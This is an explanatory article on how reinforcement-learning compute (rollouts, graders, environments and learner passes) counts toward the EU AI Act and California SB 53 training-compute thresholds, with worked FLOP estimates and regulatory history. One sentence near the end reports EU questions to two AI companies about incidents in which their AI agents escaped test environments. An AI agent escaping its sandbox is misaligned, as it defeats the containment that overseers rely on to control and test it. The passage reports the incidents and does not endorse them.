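# How reinforcement learning and simulated environments are counted in AI training-compute thresholds

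## Where does reinforcement learning spend computing power, and why do laws count it?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that a law or an official guideline uses to sort AI models. A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on certain duties, or the law presumes that it does. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of work done. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many texts write almost the same way.

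Training compute is the total number of operations that went into making one model. People disagree about what to include in that total, most of all for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, receives scores, and is adjusted to score higher. Much of the computing in RL goes into making and scoring the attempts.

The European Union has two main training-compute thresholds, and California has one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's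 SB 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explicitly includes reinforcement learning in the compute that counts, while the EU text refers more generally to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

### Why lawmakers chose a count of operations

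Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models, so they used training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute thresholds with direct tests of capability and finds that tests make a poor first filter. Evaluators have no agreed standard for the tests, small changes in wording can shift the results, and outsiders struggle to repeat them. A reliable result is also available only once the model exists, so a developer planning a training run could not tell from a test whether the law will apply to it.

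Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the link is loose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a plot of 231 language models from the research group Epoch AI. In it, models with more training compute clearly tend to predict the next piece of text better. But prediction error is a technical score, and compute is a much weaker guide to how a model does on any single task. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and the skill appeared only at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. If the jumps are real, they strengthen the case for a threshold, because a large compute figure gives a regulator reason to look for abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

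The European Commission uses training compute for its lower threshold because model size and the amount of training data both matter, and compute is typically proportional to the product of the two. A single threshold can therefore account for both. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer knows the figure early, because a large training run uses many chips for months; Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can typically be sure, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that it will cross a threshold. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and don't need to see the model to do so. Compute also costs money, and an analysis of SB 53 for the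 California Legislature defends the 10^26 threshold on the ground that it reaches only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models.

However, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. One estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Many methods applied after pre-training can also improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too. For these reasons, the paper recommends using a threshold only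 as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and *Article 51* provides for the Commission to amend the EU threshold as technology changes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually part of post-training. In the best-known example, the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, spent roughly 20% of its compute budget on post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning, though Erben and colleagues warn that a single example may not be representative. This is a good reason to count RL in laws that use compute as a proxy for capability. It is also a reason to interpret compute totals carefully, since one FLOP of RL and one FLOP of pre-training may not add the same amount of capability.

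### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at repairing software. The developer starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. The developer also has a stock of faulty programs, each with a set of tests that a correct repair will pass.

The model first reads the faulty program and writes a repair one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. A complete attempt that the developer records for training is called a rollout, and the operations used to generate attempts are called rollout compute. Developers often have the model try the same task several times so they can compare its better attempts with its worse ones.

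The code then runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, real or virtual, where a faulty program can do no harm. The sandbox compiles the repair, runs the tests and sends back the output. In many set-ups the model reads the error messages and tries again, so writing and running alternate within a single rollout. The sandbox is the environment in this example. An environment is whatever responds to the model's actions, and elsewhere it may be a game, a physics simulator or a second language model that plays a customer. The operations used to run the environment are the environment compute.

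Next a grader scores the rollout, and the operations this takes are the grader compute. For code, the grader can be a short script that turns the number of passed tests into a score, which uses almost no compute. (Running the tests could count as grader or environment compute; here it counts as environment compute, because the sandbox runs them.) Where no test exists, such as for whether code is readable, the grader is often another model. Erben and colleagues describe how AllenAI, a research institute, trained its model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers, a method related to RL, with another capable model such as GPT-4o rating the answers. When the grader is a commercial model like GPT-4o, the scoring runs on another company's hardware, and the developer cannot measure the compute it uses.

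Last, the learner (the copy of the model that changes during training) updates its weights, the adjustable numbers also called parameters. It processes the rollouts and their scores, calculates which small change to each weight would make the high-scoring attempts more likely, and applies those changes. These operations are the learner compute. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the loop repeats.

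### How to estimate the operations

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which produces output, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. A full training pass includes both, so it requires about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

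Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, and only the parameters in those parts, the "active" ones, count toward the sum. For a model with 10 billion active parameters, generating a 1,000-token rollout takes about 2×10^13 FLOP, and training on it once takes about 6×10^13 FLOP.

| Kind of compute | What runs in the coding example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
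| Rollout | The model, forward passes only | 2 FLOP per active parameter per token |
| Environment | The sandbox | Depends on the program; no fixed relation to the model's size |
| Grader | A script or another model | Almost nothing for a script; 2 FLOP per active parameter of the grading model per token it processes |
| Learner | The model, forward and backward passes | 6 FLOP per active parameter per token |

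The rule of 6 leads straight to the first of two standard formulas, the architecture-based estimate:

C ≈ 6PD

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Some papers use N instead of P and write 6ND. One of the European Commission's anonymous examples, Model A, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP, a little under the 10^23 threshold.

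The formula omits some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, and the omitted part grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a gap that Erben and colleagues put at about 6%. They recommend a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens, which could plausibly happen for a coding model that reads long files and error logs.

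The second formula, the hardware-based estimate, ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = N·L·H·U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission applies this formula to Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 use, or 1.33×10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.59×10^23 FLOP, though the Commission gives 6.5×10^23.

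The estimate assumes half of peak speed and changes in proportion to that figure. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which would put Model H between 2.6×10^23 and 7.9×10^23 FLOP. A developer can use its own logs to get a much better figure than an outsider can. Among 23 models for which both methods were possible, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when a law's thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but it is more of a problem for a model close to a threshold.

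### Why 6PD fails for reinforcement learning

The architecture-based formula, 6PD, counts 6 FLOP per parameter for every token because each token in pre-training gets a forward and a backward pass. The text already exists, so the model uses no compute to generate it, and there is no environment to run or grader to score outputs. Nearly all the compute is therefore learner compute, which the formula covers.

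For years the stages after pre-training were too small to make much difference to compute estimates. Erben and colleagues' educated guess for Llama 3.1 405B is that fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the pre-training figure. An error in counting that stage would be smaller than the uncertainty in the whole estimate. At a 20% share, as with DeepSeek-R1, the counting rule can start to matter.

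In RL it is no longer clear what D should be. The European Commission defines it as the number of tokens used for training, and includes repeats: its Model G went over 61 billion tokens 164 times and enters the formula with about 10 trillion. An RL run has at least two token counts, the tokens the model generates and the tokens the learner trains on, and each carries a different price. If the model generates G tokens and the learner makes a training pass over T tokens, then

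rollout compute + learner compute ≈ 2PG + 6PT

If the learner uses every generated token exactly once, generation and training together take 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and 6PD with D set to T, the number of tokens trained on, omits a quarter of that. If the developer discards nine in ten generated tokens and trains on the rest, the total rises to 26 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, and 6PD still counts only 6. Setting D to G, the number of tokens generated, overcounts in this second case because it includes backward passes that never took place.

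In game-playing systems, generating moves can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 by playing against itself, searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the compute used for learning would therefore include about 0.2% of the combined total. Language models do not usually search like this for every token, so this ratio is extreme and a poor guide to what to expect for a coding model.

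The formula leaves out the compute used by graders and environments. A grading model has its own parameter count, which P does not include. A sandbox that compiles and tests a program mostly performs integer and logical operations on ordinary processors. The number of operations depends on the program being tested, so it cannot be calculated from P and D.

The hardware-based formula avoids the problem with D because it counts all the work the chips do, including search and rollouts. But a developer may run the learner on one set of machines, the rollouts on a second and the sandboxes on a third, and C then depends on which machines are counted in N. If rollouts and learning share the same chips, the utilisation figure does not separate the computing power used for each.

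## What does EU guidance count when a model is trained by reinforcement learning?

*Article 51* applies the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but does not define training. The closest thing to a definition is in *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law that help courts interpret its articles. The recital includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model or program).

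Reinforcement learning (RL) is not among the examples, but it almost certainly counts as training. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft for public comment, cites another recital, number 97, which lists RL among the usual methods of training general-purpose models. It is less clear which parts of the RL loop count toward the compute total.

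The main guidance on what to count is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

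### Two definitions of training compute

In paragraph 118 of the annex, the European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for working out whether a model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative amount of compute used to train the model. A developer therefore needs a narrow count for the 10^23 test and a cumulative count for the 10^25 test, and the same RL run can come out at a different size in each. (A reader who follows the guidelines' own cross-references won't find these definitions. Paragraphs 15 and 28 refer to paragraphs 115 and 116, which deal with enforcement and with future revisions.)

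Learner compute belongs in both counts. Rollout compute belongs in the cumulative count under paragraphs 119 and 120, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the narrow count. One could argue that generating the model's attempts contributes directly, because the learner can't calculate an update without them. But "directly" must exclude something, and data generation is the obvious candidate, because the attempts affect the weights only through the learner's own passes.

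The structure of the annex also supports leaving rollouts out of the narrow count. The rule on generated data in paragraph 120 applies only to cumulative training compute, and the Commission would probably not have needed a separate rule if generating data were already a direct contribution. This is an inference, and the annex has no reinforcement learning example to confirm it.

Counting rollouts can move a model across the lower threshold. A hypothetical language model with 10 billion parameters takes about 9×10^22 FLOP to pre-train on 1.5 trillion tokens. In RL, the model then generates 1 trillion tokens of rollouts, which takes 2×10^22 FLOP, and the learner trains on a tenth of them, which takes 6×10^21 FLOP. The total is 9.6×10^22 FLOP without the rollouts, just under the threshold of 10^23, and 1.16×10^23 FLOP with them.

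This may matter little in practice, because the 10^23 threshold is only indicative. Under paragraph 20, a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model above it is not if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech. The definition also matters for the rule that makes a downstream modifier a provider once its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission explains this rule in its answers to common questions.

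### An RL run under the cumulative count

The Commission considered it infeasible to list everything that counts, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. Its general rule, in paragraph 119, is that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Paragraphs 120 to 122 add specific inclusions and exclusions, which apply to an RL run as follows.

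| Part of the run | Cumulative count for the 10^25 test | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's forward and backward passes | Counts | 119 |
| Rollouts that the learner trains on | Count, if the data is not public | 120 |
| Rollouts that the developer discards | Count, if the learner trains on others from the same non-public batch | 120 |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer starts from or merges | Counts | 121 |
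| Generating data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | 122 |
| Training a reward model or value function | Need not count | 122 |
| Evaluations that only measure the model | Need not count | 122 |
| Failed experiments with discarded results | Need not count | 122 |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | 122 |
| Running the grader | No specific rule | 119 |
| Running the environment | No specific rule | 119 |

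The case for counting rollouts rests mostly on paragraph 120, which covers the forward passes used to generate non-public synthetic data but does not mention rollouts by name. The general rule in paragraph 119 would also cover the compute used for rollouts, because the model could not have learned from its attempts without it. That rule would apply even if, as a developer might argue, synthetic data includes only data prepared before training and not rollouts generated during it. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose their own tests for what to include in the total.

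Discarded samples count too. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It has to count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. For a model with 10 billion active parameters and samples of 1,000 tokens, generating all 100 takes about 2×10^15 FLOP, and one training pass over the best 10 takes about 6×10^14. Generation therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the compute in this step, and most of it produces samples that are discarded.

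The line between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is less clear. Paragraph 122 exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learned by humans, and one of its examples is a failed experiment in generating synthetic data. If an RL run goes wrong after two weeks and the developer returns to an earlier copy of the weights, the compute from those two weeks looks exempt, because the engineers learned something from the run but it had no effect on the restored model. If the developer later trains on some of the rollouts from those two weeks, the compute used to generate them counts.

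Read literally, the exemption for public data in paragraph 122 would also let a developer publish rollouts it generated itself and leave them out of the compute total. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but a developer knows which rollouts it generated. Under the general rule, those rollouts would count, and it is unclear from the annex which rule should prevail.

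#### Graders and value functions

The Commission exempts the training of "auxiliary" models, such as reward models and value functions. (A value function predicts how well an attempt will score, which helps the learner judge whether an action was better or worse than expected.) The exemption covers only their training, and the annex has no rule for running a grader that is itself a language model.

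In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another, called the parent. A developer need not count the compute that trained the parent, but if the parent generates non-public text for the new model to learn from, those forward passes count under paragraph 120. By analogy, running a grader would count even though training it would not. The general rule also supports this result, because the grader's scores determine which way the weights move. However, a score is not obviously "data" in the sense of paragraph 120, and a developer could argue that the Commission meant to leave out auxiliary models altogether.

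Another problem arises when the value function and the main model share a network. The exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". But training the value function in a shared network also changes the main model's parameters, and paragraph 119 requires providers to include any compute that contributes directly to such changes, so the same backward pass is exempt and yet must be counted. Counting it is safer for a developer because the exemption is optional.

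#### Environments

The lists of inclusions and exclusions don't mention running the environment, so the general rule applies, and whether the compute counts depends on what the environment is. If a second language model plays a customer, it writes part of the text in the rollout, and its forward passes look much like generating synthetic data. A physics simulator on graphics chips performs floating-point operations that contribute to what the model learns, so the general rule seems to cover it, although no specific provision does.

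A code sandbox is harder to count than a simulator. It contributes to the model's capabilities in the same causal sense, but it mostly performs integer and logical operations, and Article 51 measures computation in floating-point operations. The Commission's instruction to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", concerns the number of digits that a chip handles and does not require developers to convert other kinds of operation into FLOP. A developer could therefore accept that the sandbox contributes and still report almost no compute for it.

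Evaluations during the run are exempt if they are "purely diagnostic". A developer that tests its model every night on tasks held back from training can leave those tests out of the count. If the developer then trains on the transcripts, the tests are no longer purely diagnostic and the exemption no longer seems to apply.

### Formulas for full passes, and a 30% margin

The annex gives no formula for a rollout. Its architecture-based approach, which leads to 6PD, covers only full passes, which combine a forward and a backward pass. A developer that follows paragraph 120 has to add the forward passes of its rollouts itself.

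The formula is also inconsistent with the sentence before it. That sentence refers to the number of full passes, while the formula uses the "number of forward passes made during training". The two numbers are equal in pre-training but differ in RL. The developer that discards nine in ten generated tokens actually uses 26 FLOP per parameter for each token kept. The formula gives 6 if the developer enters only full passes, or 66 if it enters every forward pass and counts each at the full-pass rate, and neither figure is what paragraphs 119 and 120 require.

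The hardware-based approach accounts for rollouts better if the developer includes the machines that generated them. The developer can add up periods that used different numbers of chips and average the peak speeds of different chip types, so the approach suits a run spread over several clusters. But it also counts work that the Commission exempts, such as recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. A developer that wants the exemptions has to subtract that work separately.

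Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. A report of 1.0×10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure lies between 0.7×10^25 and 1.3×10^25. The margin can therefore determine whether a model is reported as above or below the threshold. A provider whose model took 1.25×10^25 FLOP could in good faith report 9.7×10^24, which is below the threshold but within the allowed error.

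The 30% margin is wide compared with the rollout compute in many runs. Suppose a developer omits all rollout compute but counts everything else correctly, and that RL consists only of rollouts and learning. If the learner trains once on every generated token, the omission reaches 30% of the reported figure only when RL accounts for about 92% of all training compute. If the developer discards nine in ten tokens and trains once on the rest, the omission reaches 30% when RL accounts for about 30% of the total. With the same discard rate and RL at 20% of the total, like post-training's share in DeepSeek-R1, the omission would be about 18%.

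A provider probably can't use the margin to justify a deliberate omission of this kind, because the margin applies to its best judgement of the amount, and under paragraph 120 that amount includes the forward passes. But a regulator that sees only a total within the expected range would have trouble telling a deliberate omission from an ordinary error. The notification must contain the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and a description of the method, but the guidelines do not ask for separate figures for rollouts, graders and environments.

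### Notification when the threshold falls inside the RL run

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can therefore fall long before cumulative compute passes 10^25 operations. Under paragraph 31, a provider should estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate doesn't exceed it, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

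This works well when pre-training uses most of the compute, because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. The length of an RL run is harder to predict, since a developer may extend it for as long as the scores keep rising. For example, a developer might plan 8×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1×10^24 of RL. The total is 9×10^24, so no notification is due. Months later the RL results look good, and the developer decides to use another 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.05×10^25. The two weeks start at the latest when it makes that decision, because it then knows the model will cross the threshold. They may start earlier if the developer could already foresee that it was reasonably likely to extend the run.

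The counting rule also affects when a developer must notify the European Commission. If the developer in this example omitted 2×10^24 FLOP of discarded rollouts from its plan, the correct estimate was 1.1×10^25 FLOP from the beginning, and the notification was due before pre-training started. According to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file notifications through an online platform called EU SEND. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider.

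A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. This could help a provider whose compute total is large mainly because it discarded many rollouts. The provider would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission would also consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. The duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold and continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses the risks those measures are meant to reduce.

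### Training after release

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, belongs to the same model, and the provider has to monitor the model's compute throughout that lifecycle. Recital 111, by contrast, refers to activities "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count stops when the model goes into use.

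For example, a developer releases a model after 9×10^24 FLOP of training and later uses another 2×10^24 on RL for an updated version. If the count stops at first release, it stays at 9×10^24. Under the guidelines, it reaches 1.1×10^25 and the model crosses the threshold. One way to reconcile the texts is to treat each update as a new deployment, so that the additional RL still comes before the updated version is deployed. *Article 51* also has no cut-off date, and a recital cannot easily narrow the article it explains. The Commission's reading therefore seems stronger, but a provider could use the recital's wording to argue against it.

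It is unclear how to count compute over the whole lifecycle when a developer makes several products from one pre-trained model. Suppose the developer runs RL separately for a coding version and a customer-service version. The guidelines treat both as the same model because they descend from the same large pre-training run, which suggests adding the two RL runs together. But the general rule in paragraph 119 suggests counting them separately, since RL on customer service contributed nothing to the coding version. If the developer merges the two sets of weights, both runs count under paragraph 121.

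It is also hard to say what counts when a developer trains a later version of a model on answers that the released version gave to customers. The answers are model-generated and usually not public, so paragraph 120 could cover the forward passes that produced them. But the developer ran those passes to serve customers, while recital 111 concerns activities meant to enhance capabilities. The annex does not address data that comes from ordinary use.

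### What changed from the April 2025 draft

In its consultation draft, the European Commission named reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from people's judgements, as an activity that counts towards training compute. The final annex does not mention reinforcement learning, though it deals with reward models and discarded samples, which both matter in this kind of training.

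| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards 10^25? | Activities that are part of training or feed directly into it | All compute that contributes to capabilities, with listed exemptions |
| Discarded samples | Reasonable estimates where the provider doesn't know the rejection rate | Count, with the 100-samples example |
| Training a reward model | No specific rule | Need not count |
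| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Estimate before pre-training | Pre-training compute only | Cumulative training compute |
| Large further training by the same provider | Can create a distinct model | Remains the same model |
| Indicative threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The change to the advance estimate matters most for RL. In the draft, the Commission accepted that providers might not know before pre-training how much compute the later stages would take, but considered this tolerable because pre-training still made up the "vast majority" of the total. The final guidelines require an estimate of the whole amount, including RL that may be months away. This closes a gap for models that cross the threshold late, but developers may find the total hard to forecast. The wider margin of error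 partly addresses that difficulty.

The treatment of further training also changed. Under the draft, a provider that used more than about 3×10^24 FLOP to modify its own systemic-risk model would have been presumed to have made a distinct model that needed its own risk assessment. A long RL run could have exceeded that amount. Under the final text, further training is part of the existing model's lifecycle, and the provider has to assess and mitigate risks continuously.

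### Revisions and enforcement up to late 2026

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, also anticipated further changes. As of May 2026, the Commission's publication page still had only the July 2025 version. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the threshold in *Article 51* remained at 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

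Technical standards haven't filled the gaps either. The Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and it also covered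 copyright. Neither group was reported to cover how training compute is counted.

The AI Office's requests may still affect what providers count. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A provider can't check the 10^25 criterion without deciding whether to count the compute used for its rollouts, graders and environments.

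In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said investigations were also possible but did not announce one, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from the same month in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, including their compute use. They argued that the strictest duties depend on these declarations.

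## What do US laws and rules elsewhere count?

California's SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning (RL) toward its compute threshold, while the EU guidelines only imply that RL counts. But the law has no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so developers have less guidance on which parts of an RL run to include. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition, with the same gaps.

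### What SB 53 includes

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the first training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A foundation model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a system that only plays Go would fall outside the law, however much compute it used to play against itself.

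The threshold applies to the combined compute of the training stages, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the total as cumulative. A model with 8×10^25 operations of pre-training and 3×10^25 of RL reaches 1.1×10^26, so it is a frontier model even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. If the company in this example planned the RL from the outset, it became a frontier developer when pre-training began.

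Rollout compute probably counts toward the total, because the law refers to computing *for* reinforcement learning, and RL requires generating attempts. A developer could argue that the law's sentence only lists the stages of training, and that an operation within a stage counts only if it trains the model, which might mean only the learner's passes. The broad reading fits the wording better, but the law doesn't rule out the narrow one.

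Whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters takes 9×10^25 operations to pre-train. Generating 20 trillion tokens of rollouts then takes 8×10^24 operations, and training on a quarter of those tokens takes 6×10^24. The total is 9.6×10^25 operations without rollout generation and 1.04×10^26 with it.

Running a grading model during RL fits the same phrase as generating rollouts. Training a reward model beforehand is harder to classify, because it trains a different model. The Commission expressly exempts it, while SB 53 has no list of exemptions.

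SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data either. Compute used to generate text before pre-training begins counts only if it is "for the original training run". Counting it stretches that phrase, since the same logic would also count the compute used to collect and filter web pages.

An abandoned RL run probably doesn't count toward the total, just as it doesn't in the EU, because it wasn't part of the released model's training. Discarded rollouts from a successful run should count if any rollouts do, for the same reason as in the Commission's example of 100 samples.

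SB 53 also has no formula for estimating compute and no margin of error like the EU's 30%. The transparency report for a new frontier model must list things like its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a developer that leaves out its rollouts and arrives at 9.6×10^25 to show anyone the calculation.

### Does "integer" bring in code sandboxes?

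The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, so a developer can report almost no compute for a code sandbox or an ordinary simulator that does mostly integer work. California's threshold also counts integer operations, so a developer can't exclude that work on the grounds that it isn't floating-point.

But an integer operation counts only if the developer used it to train the model. The argument for including sandboxes relies on the phrase about computing for reinforcement learning. The sandbox runs only because of the RL run, and without the sandbox's output the model would have no score to learn from.

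The argument against counting a compiler's operations is that a compiler doesn't train anything. It produces information that the learner later uses, as a web crawler does in pre-training. If every integer operation that helped the run counted, a developer would also have to include those of the crawler, the file system and the software that moves data between machines. The Legislature probably didn't intend that, since the definition is meant to pick out a few very large models.

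A more natural explanation for the word "integer" is that neural networks can run on integer arithmetic, so a threshold limited to floating-point operations would let a developer avoid the law by changing the number format. On this reading, "integer or floating-point" describes the model's arithmetic, and ordinary sandbox code doesn't count toward the threshold. This seems the better reading, although the text doesn't explicitly exclude environments.

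Counting ordinary sandboxes would hardly change the total. A processor core performs very roughly 10^10 simple operations per second, so a million cores running for 100 days would perform about 9×10^22, less than 0.1% of California's threshold. Instructions that handle many numbers at once could raise this tenfold, but it would still be under 1%. Physics simulators on graphics chips and language models that play customers use far more compute, but both do mainly floating-point work or run on the same chips as the model, so the word "integer" makes little difference to how they are counted.

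The distinction between integer and floating-point operations may matter more for rollouts. A developer can convert a copy of the model's weights to small integers so that it generates text more efficiently, while the learner keeps working in floating-point numbers. Much of the rollout compute is then integer arithmetic. California's threshold counts these operations like any others. In the EU, a developer could argue that they aren't floating-point computation at all, though that would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule to count all compute that contributed to capabilities.

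### Who can clarify the California definition

The California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The Legislature would have to amend the law to adopt any changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions, but legislators replaced that power with the Department's report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Attorney General still enforces the law and could take a position on whether rollouts count when seeking penalties in court, but the court would have to decide the question.

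SB 53 also directs the Department to consider that developers should be able to work out early and easily whether the law covers them, and that outsiders should be able to verify the answer. These aims can favour different counting rules. Leaving out rollouts would make the total easier to forecast before training, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts the model will need. But if rollouts and learning share chips, an outsider who sees only the total chip-hours could not verify a count that excludes rollouts.

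The Department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal rule on counting compute could therefore influence California's rules through those recommendations.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given an agency more power. Under the final version, available in the legislative database LegiPlex, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The agency could therefore have written counting rules without new legislation.

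SB 1047 also treated later training differently from SB 53. Under the version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A separate threshold of 3×10^25 operations applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. If RL counted as fine-tuning, another company could have trained a covered model with 2×10^25 operations of RL without creating a new covered model under that test. SB 53 has a single threshold, and every later stage of training counts toward it.

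### New York and Illinois

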